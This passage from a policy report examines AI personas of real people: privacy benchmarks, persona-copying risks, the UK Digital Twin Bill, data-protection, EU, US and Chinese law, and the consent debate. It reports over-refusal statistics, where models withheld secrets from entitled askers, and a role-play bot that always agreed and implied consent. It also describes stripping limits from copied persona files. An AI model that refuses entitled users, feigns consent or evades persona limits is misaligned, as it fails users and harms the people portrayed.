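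Muse told Vanniall that it had no private details about her, so the test did not involve a leak. But a fan who rehearses with a character who always agrees may expect the same from the real woman. At a recent convention, a fan had grabbed Vanniall and pulled her toward the bathrooms after she said no, and he let go only when she mentioned security. She wanted to know whether Muse would discourage someone who behaved like that. Like Florence's chatbots, the role-play created a false impression of consent, in this case for a fan who might meet the woman at a convention. A single test can't show how often Muse fails, but this failure took only ordinary conversation.

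### What the limits cost

Strict limits make personas less useful, sometimes to the people they are meant to serve. Without the privacy instruction, the models in PrivacyBench withheld secrets from people who were allowed to know them in about 36% of conversations. With it, the rate fell to 28%, so on average the models became both more discreet and more helpful. But when the questioner only steered toward the topic, the instruction raised GPT-5 Nano's rate from 24% to 38%, although some of those questioners may never have clearly asked for the secret.

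Park and colleagues point out that group totals are of little use to researchers who want simulated people to interact with one another, because those simulations need each persona's answers. Reviewing every project takes time, and a small company or a private individual is unlikely to have a review committee.

Personas can predict survey answers almost as well when much of the source material is removed. In the Stanford study, personas given only a person's demographic details matched that person's survey answers 60.4% of the time, and those given the full interview matched them 69.4% of the time. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of the interview, the figure was still 67.1%, which preserves about three-quarters of the improvement over demographic details alone. Replacing the interview with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%. An operator who wants to predict survey answers could therefore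 keep a summary and delete the original wording, which would be valuable to an impersonator, with little loss of accuracy.

The same results also raise a privacy concern, because a persona given a fifth of the interview can still predict a great deal. Park and colleagues found that interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting sentences that directly state a fact does not prevent most of these inferences.

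Some of the burden falls on the subjects. Bersin asks whether employee personas force everyone to clean up their files and avoid putting personal information online. If so, employees take on extra work and become more guarded with one another so that their employer can run the system safely. A persona that draws only on a shared project folder would avoid much of this but would answer fewer questions.

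Narrow personas usually offer the best balance between usefulness and risk. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* argues that such simulations should be tools for specific contexts. This makes limits easier to set. If a persona is for questions about code reviews, its operator can tell which records it needs and who should have access. If it is meant to represent the whole person to everyone, almost any fact might be relevant to someone.

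### Operators who ignore the limits

All of these limits depend on an operator who, unlike Florence, wants them. An employer can keep employees' messages away from outsiders by running Viven on the company's own computers, but the employer still controls the system and may be the one the employee most wants to keep out.

Limits also fail when people can copy a persona's files. Anyone who downloads a persona skill can delete the line that forbids a topic and run the skill without a log or a label. The original operator can't withdraw the copy or make it expire. Keeping the records on a server, as Stanford does, prevents this unless someone steals them or an insider leaks them.

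Even when a persona runs on a server, a visitor can save its replies and use them to build a copy without the limits. A question limit also slows this copying. At five questions a day, a visitor would need 100 days to collect 500 training examples, the number that was enough in Shi and colleagues' study, though opening more accounts would shorten this. The copy would imitate the persona rather than the person and would lack any record the original never used, which is another reason to leave secrets out of the original.

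Subjects must rely on hosting sites, model companies, and the courts for help against a hostile operator. Site owners can remove a persona and model companies can refuse to run it, but neither can do much about a persona that someone runs on their own computer with a freely available model.

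## The UK Digital Twin Bill and the law on personas made without consent

A legal ban on personas made without consent could apply to operators who ignore technical limits. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, proposed one on September 9, 2026. In her press release, *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill* (Onwurah, 2026), she objects mainly to large companies, including platforms and chatbot makers, that model people from their friends, likes, purchases and streaming choices, then use the models to predict behavior and target advertising. She calls this "stealth-twinning". The press release does not mention chatbots of co-workers or former partners, but her definition is broad enough to include them.

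### What the bill would ban

In a three-page description of the bill, Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, gives a provisional definition of a digital twin. It has four parts:

- It is a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual.
- Someone made it with a computer, AI or other technology.
- Its purpose is to simulate human appearance, "cognitive performance" or both.
- It has characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences.

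Nobody could create such a twin without the individual's explicit consent. Onwurah takes this standard from the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, which uses it for sensitive information such as health records. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. An employee who agreed to a persona for her own team would not have agreed to let the company sell it. Many employees could not give valid consent, because it is hard to refuse an employer.

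Children under 13 could not consent, and the description leaves open whether a parent could consent for them. If a parent could not, the bill would ban all digital twins of young children. Onwurah may intend this, since she worries about cameras in cots and "smart" toys that record a child from birth.

She also plans exemptions and gives two examples, educational research and people who have died. The exemption for people who have died would allow the student in Hou's report to keep the persona of his father. It would also allow a stranger to publish a chatbot of a murdered teenager, unless Parliament added conditions. Journalism, satire, biography and private use are not among her examples.

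### The bill's chances

The bill, officially the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill, has made no visible progress since September. UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), a record dated September 10, lists its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, for November 13. But the agenda for that day in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) has 22 other bills for second reading and omits this one. The agenda for December 4 omits it too.

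Neither agenda gives a reason, but one possibility is that the bill had no printed text. According to the Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022), a bill cannot progress unless its text is printed before second reading, and MPs who mainly want publicity are unlikely to go to that trouble.

Onwurah used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP who isn't a minister make a ten-minute speech for a new bill at a busy time of day. According to figures in the Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)*, only five of 806 such bills became law in the parliamentary sessions from 2010–12 to 2023–24, none of them after the 2017–19 session. Opponents can often stop such a bill by talking until the time runs out, and if MPs have not debated it by the end of the day, a single objection is enough. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker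 says*, judged Onwurah's bill unlikely to pass without government support.

A failed bill can still influence the government. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes how one MP blocked a 2018 bill against "upskirting" (secretly taking photographs under someone's clothing), after which the government introduced its own legislation. Ministers are already considering changes to data law. In the UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (July 2026), they asked for evidence on how that law works with AI and said the answers could lead to anything from new guidance to fundamental reform.

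### Four tests of the definition

The bill's official summary, known as its long title, differs from Onwurah's definition. It covers software that uses or holds personal data in order to model someone's preferences or behavior, and it mentions neither consent nor a ban. The two versions give different results for some common cases:

| Example | Onwurah's definition | Long title |
|---|---|---|
| Persona skill of a co-worker | Covered | Probably covered once an agent runs it |
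| Private chatbot of an ex-partner | Covered | Covered |
| Parody chatbot of a government minister | Covered | Covered if built from the minister's data |
| Advertising profile | Unclear | Covered |

A persona skill clearly represents an individual and simulates how that person thinks. However, it is a set of text files, so a lawyer could argue that it is not "software" until an AI agent uses it. The work file that Colleague Skill produces is harder to classify, because a checklist for reviewing code may closely copy an engineer's judgment without representing the engineer as a person. If the bill covered such files, a company might need a former employee's permission to use a detailed manual.

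The chatbot that imitates an ex fits both versions of the definition, even if its operator never shows it to anyone. A chatbot that parodies a minister's speeches also fits, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the imitation is funny, critical or obviously false.

Onwurah cares most about advertising profiles, the case her definition fits worst. A database entry that records an interest in running shoes contains a preference, but it hardly simulates anyone's "cognitive performance". A system that predicts which of two advertisements a person will click comes closer. In her press release, she promises a definition that covers any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. That would include music recommendations and perhaps a supermarket's loyalty scheme. People would probably click through the resulting consent forms without reading them.

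Separate rules for personas and advertising profiles would be better. A chatbot that speaks as Marta can mislead her neighbor and embarrass her at work, while an advertising profile is used to influence Marta herself, and nobody talks to it. A rule for personas could cover systems that answer or act as an identifiable real person and leave advertising profiles to data protection law.

### What data protection law already gives a subject

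Subjects in the EU and the UK already have substantial rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, which are very similar on the points that matter here. Both laws cover information about identifiable living people, including opinions, guesses and mistakes, but not information about the dead. Marta's public posts are therefore personal data, and so is a persona's wrong guess about her street.

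An operator who gets the records from somewhere other than the subject must normally tell the subject within a month unless, for example, this would take disproportionate effort. If operators followed this rule, far fewer people would have personas they didn't know about.

The operator also needs a *lawful basis*, one of the grounds that each law lists for using personal data. Without consent, the most likely basis is "legitimate interests", which requires the operator to have a legitimate purpose, need the data for it, and show that the subject's interests do not outweigh it. A company could probably meet all three conditions for keeping a departed engineer's review checklist, but it would struggle to show that it also needs to imitate her jokes and punctuation.

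Stricter rules apply to *sensitive data*, which includes health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity, sex life and sexual orientation. The operator needs an additional justification, such as that the subject gave explicit consent or clearly made the information public. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that information can count as sensitive if it reveals such a fact indirectly, in a case about publishing a partner's name, from which readers could infer someone's sexual orientation. The ruling does not bind British courts, but it makes the inferences in Staab and colleagues' experiments a legal problem as well as a technical one.

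The largest gap for personas is the *household exemption*. Neither law applies to individuals who use data for purely personal or household activities. A man who builds a chatbot of his ex on his own laptop and shows it to nobody is probably exempt. He loses the exemption if he puts the chatbot on a public site, because the EU court held in 2003 that publishing people's details to an unlimited audience online is not a household activity. A company that provides him with the tool is not exempt. He can also still be prosecuted if he uses what he learns to stalk her.

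A subject who finds a persona can use several other rights:

- Access: the subject can ask for a copy of the data and find out where it came from.
- Accuracy: the operator must take reasonable steps to correct or delete false information.
- Objection: if the operator relies on legitimate interests, it must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.
- Erasure: the operator must delete data that it used unlawfully, or that it has no remaining grounds to keep.

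People have an absolute right to object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling, so they can already stop a company from building the kind of advertising profile that Onwurah describes. But they have to know about the profile and object to it, whereas her bill would require the company to get their permission first.

The legal requirement of accuracy is hard to apply to a persona. An operator can correct a false birth date in a stored record. But when the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' study named the wrong film, *The Room*, the answer probably came from the model's general knowledge, so there may have been no record to correct. Even if the operator added the right film, the model might still invent a favorite restaurant. Erasure is also difficult once the data has been used to fine-tune a model or other people have copied a skill file.

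All these rights also require someone to enforce them against, and an anonymous contributor to a public gallery may never answer a request. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published five days after Onwurah introduced her bill, calls the UK's legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused". The committee of MPs and peers found that many regulators have some responsibility for AI harms but that none coordinates the others.

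### The European duty to disclose an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI. This duty applies whatever a system's risk category (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). The EU recently postponed many of the Act's other duties but left Article 50 largely unchanged (Ropes & Gray, *You Talkin' to Me?*, 2026). On the same day, a separate requirement took effect for new systems to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply (European Commission, 2026).

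The duty to disclose falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and offers it under their own name. A startup that sells personas built on another company's model can therefore be a provider. According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), providers must design their systems so that users are informed. They need not disclose what would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Mondaq (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

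Liu and colleagues instructed their chatbots to introduce themselves as the subject if anyone asked. A company that offered such a product in the EU today, with no interviewer to warn visitors, would probably break this rule. The rule would be much less useful to Marta's neighbor Joan if a scammer used a persona to draft a message and then sent it by hand, since Joan would never interact with the AI system. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, but it defines them as images, audio or video. Its rule for text covers material published to inform people about matters of public interest, so neither rule covers a private note in Marta's style.

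Article 50 protects visitors from one kind of deception but does little for the person portrayed. It does not require the operator to disclose whether that person agreed to the persona.

### American laws on names, faces and voices

In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes it as a protection against the unauthorized commercial use of someone's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. It comes mostly from state law and varies widely. California and New York protect private people as well as celebrities, while some states require the person's identity to have commercial value, which a private person may find harder to prove than the fact that a company used her name.

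The commercial requirement leaves a serious gap for personas. A startup that advertises a chatbot under a real consultant's name may be liable, but a man who gives away a chatbot of his ex-girlfriend may not be. She might have a claim under some states' privacy laws if he published intimate facts about her, or under the federal cyberstalking law if he did it to harass her.

Text-only imitation is also harder to challenge than a copied voice. The right of publicity can cover the use of a name next to AI-written text, but it does not normally protect a writing style. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin brought a class action against Superhuman, the parent company of the writing assistant Grammarly, over a feature that offered AI-written advice under the names of real writers. Writers would have much less to sue over if the advice imitated their style without using their names.

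Newer state laws deal with digital replicas, but mostly of the face and voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 added voice to the state's existing protection and applies to everyone, famous or not. Onwurah cites it as a model, along with laws in France and Denmark. She says the French rules cover pictures and deepfakes, the Tennessee act covers name, photograph, voice and likeness, and the Danish changes cover face, voice and body. Her bill would go considerably further than all three by covering simulated knowledge and personality.

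The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital replicas. It would protect private individuals and make platforms remove replicas after a valid complaint. But it defines a replica as a highly realistic representation of someone's voice or visual likeness, so it would not cover a text chatbot. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

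### China's rules on human-like AI

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that simulate human personality and form emotional connections with users. The draft required providers to tell people they were talking to an AI and to remind them after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibited services from simulating an elderly user's relatives. This ban would protect some people from fraud, but it could also stop an elderly widow from talking to a persona of her husband.

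A separate draft, on "digital humans", divides responsibility among technology providers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the results. Qian and Yu explain that users would share duties with service providers, including disclosing identity, reviewing content and responding to risks. This division suits persona skills, because the person who chooses the subject is often using someone else's tool.

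Chinese law also protects the dead better than British data protection law. Close relatives have some rights over a dead person's data, and they can sue over harm to that person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Zhang Xuefeng's family may therefore have a claim that a British family would lack. But China's data law, like the GDPR, exempts personal and family use.

According to Qian and Yu, data protection law in both Europe and China covers personal information and copyright law covers written works, but neither clearly covers an employee's judgment. A company might therefore use a copy of that judgment without asking the employee or sharing the profits.

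The laws protect different people from different things:

| Law | Protects private people? | Covers text-only imitation? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU data protection | Yes, while they are alive | Yes, if it uses personal data | Purely personal use |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, mainly as visitors | Yes, in a live chat | The subject's consent |
| US right of publicity | In many states | Sometimes, if it uses a name | Noncommercial use |
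| NO FAKES Act (if passed) | Yes | No | Text |
| Chinese data and civil law | Yes, with some rights after death | Yes, if it uses personal data | Personal and family use |

### The case against requiring consent

A consent rule would give every subject a veto, including people whom others have good reason to examine. A newspaper might build a chatbot from a minister's speeches so voters can ask how the minister's position on housing has changed. The minister would probably refuse permission if the answers were embarrassing. Sawyer and Canham's chatbot of Chief Justice John Roberts raises the same problem, because lawyers have a legitimate interest in studying how a judge reasons.

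Biographers don't need their subjects' permission, and many of the best biographies would not exist if they did. Satirists need that freedom even more. Exempting dead subjects from a consent requirement would help historians but not anyone who writes about a living politician or executive.

The objection is weaker for research. Park and colleagues obtained consent from more than 1,000 people, so large studies are possible under a consent rule. The rule would be a greater obstacle to research on public posts by people whom researchers cannot contact. It is also unclear whether an exemption for "educational research" would cover a company's safety team or an independent journalist.

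Private reflection is the hardest case. People have long imagined conversations with an ex or an estranged parent, written letters they never sent, or rehearsed an argument with a friend. Someone who does this with a chatbot may be trying to understand a painful relationship. A complete ban would outlaw this, and the authorities could enforce it only by searching people's private files. But the same chatbot could help an abusive man work out how to get his former partner to meet him, and she may never find out that he used it.

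Onwurah answers that no one "has the right to impersonate you for gain". She wants the law to establish that "there is only one me, for everyone". Supporters could add that a biography, unlike a persona, does not produce new first-person statements at any hour for anyone who asks, and that Parliament can write exemptions for other cases. UK data protection law already lets journalists, academics, artists and writers set aside many of its rules if they reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that following the rules would be incompatible with their work.

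The reply works well for commercial impersonation of private people, but Onwurah's proposed ban also covers impersonation that isn't for gain. Exemptions also help a large newspaper more than a student with a satirical website, who may take the site down after a threatening letter because she can't afford a lawyer.

A narrower consent rule would avoid most of these problems. It could apply to personas of private people that an operator publishes, sells or uses at work. For public figures, the law could allow labeled personas based on their public record while prohibiting disclosure of home addresses and family details. Many journalists and biographers could also use a chatbot that answers questions about the person in the third person and cites its sources. That would preserve most of the information and make readers much less likely to mistake an invented answer for a real statement. Satire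 would still need room for the first person, because parody rarely works without it.

### Separate duties for operators, platforms and model providers

The operator should have to get consent, because it chooses the subject and the records. It should also keep a list of its sources, respond to corrections and delete the persona when consent ends. These duties would be reasonable for a company that makes personas of its employees, but much too heavy for someone who asks a general chatbot to play their boss before a difficult meeting.

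Platforms often cannot know whether the person a character imitates agreed to it, but they can offer a quick complaint process that doesn't require that person to open an account. They can also ask for proof of permission when an upload names a private person, and stop the same persona from reappearing under another name. The UK's Online Safety Act already places some duties on platforms. In November 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, confirmed that the Act applies to chatbots that users create and share, including those that imitate real people. Platforms must assess the risk of illegal material, such as harassment, and remove it when they learn of it. A persona that is merely false or intrusive may be legal, so these duties do not replace a right to have it taken down.

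Model providers are further from the person being imitated, and many of their customers have that person's permission. Requiring providers to verify consent for every imitation would mean monitoring a vast number of private conversations. A more practical rule would make them refuse the most dangerous disclosures, such as a private person's home address, and cut off customers who repeatedly build abusive personas. The Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that powerful AI developers can too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems, and that responsibility should sit with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. For a leaked address, that could be the operator who put it in the prompt, the platform that published the character, or the company whose model found it online.
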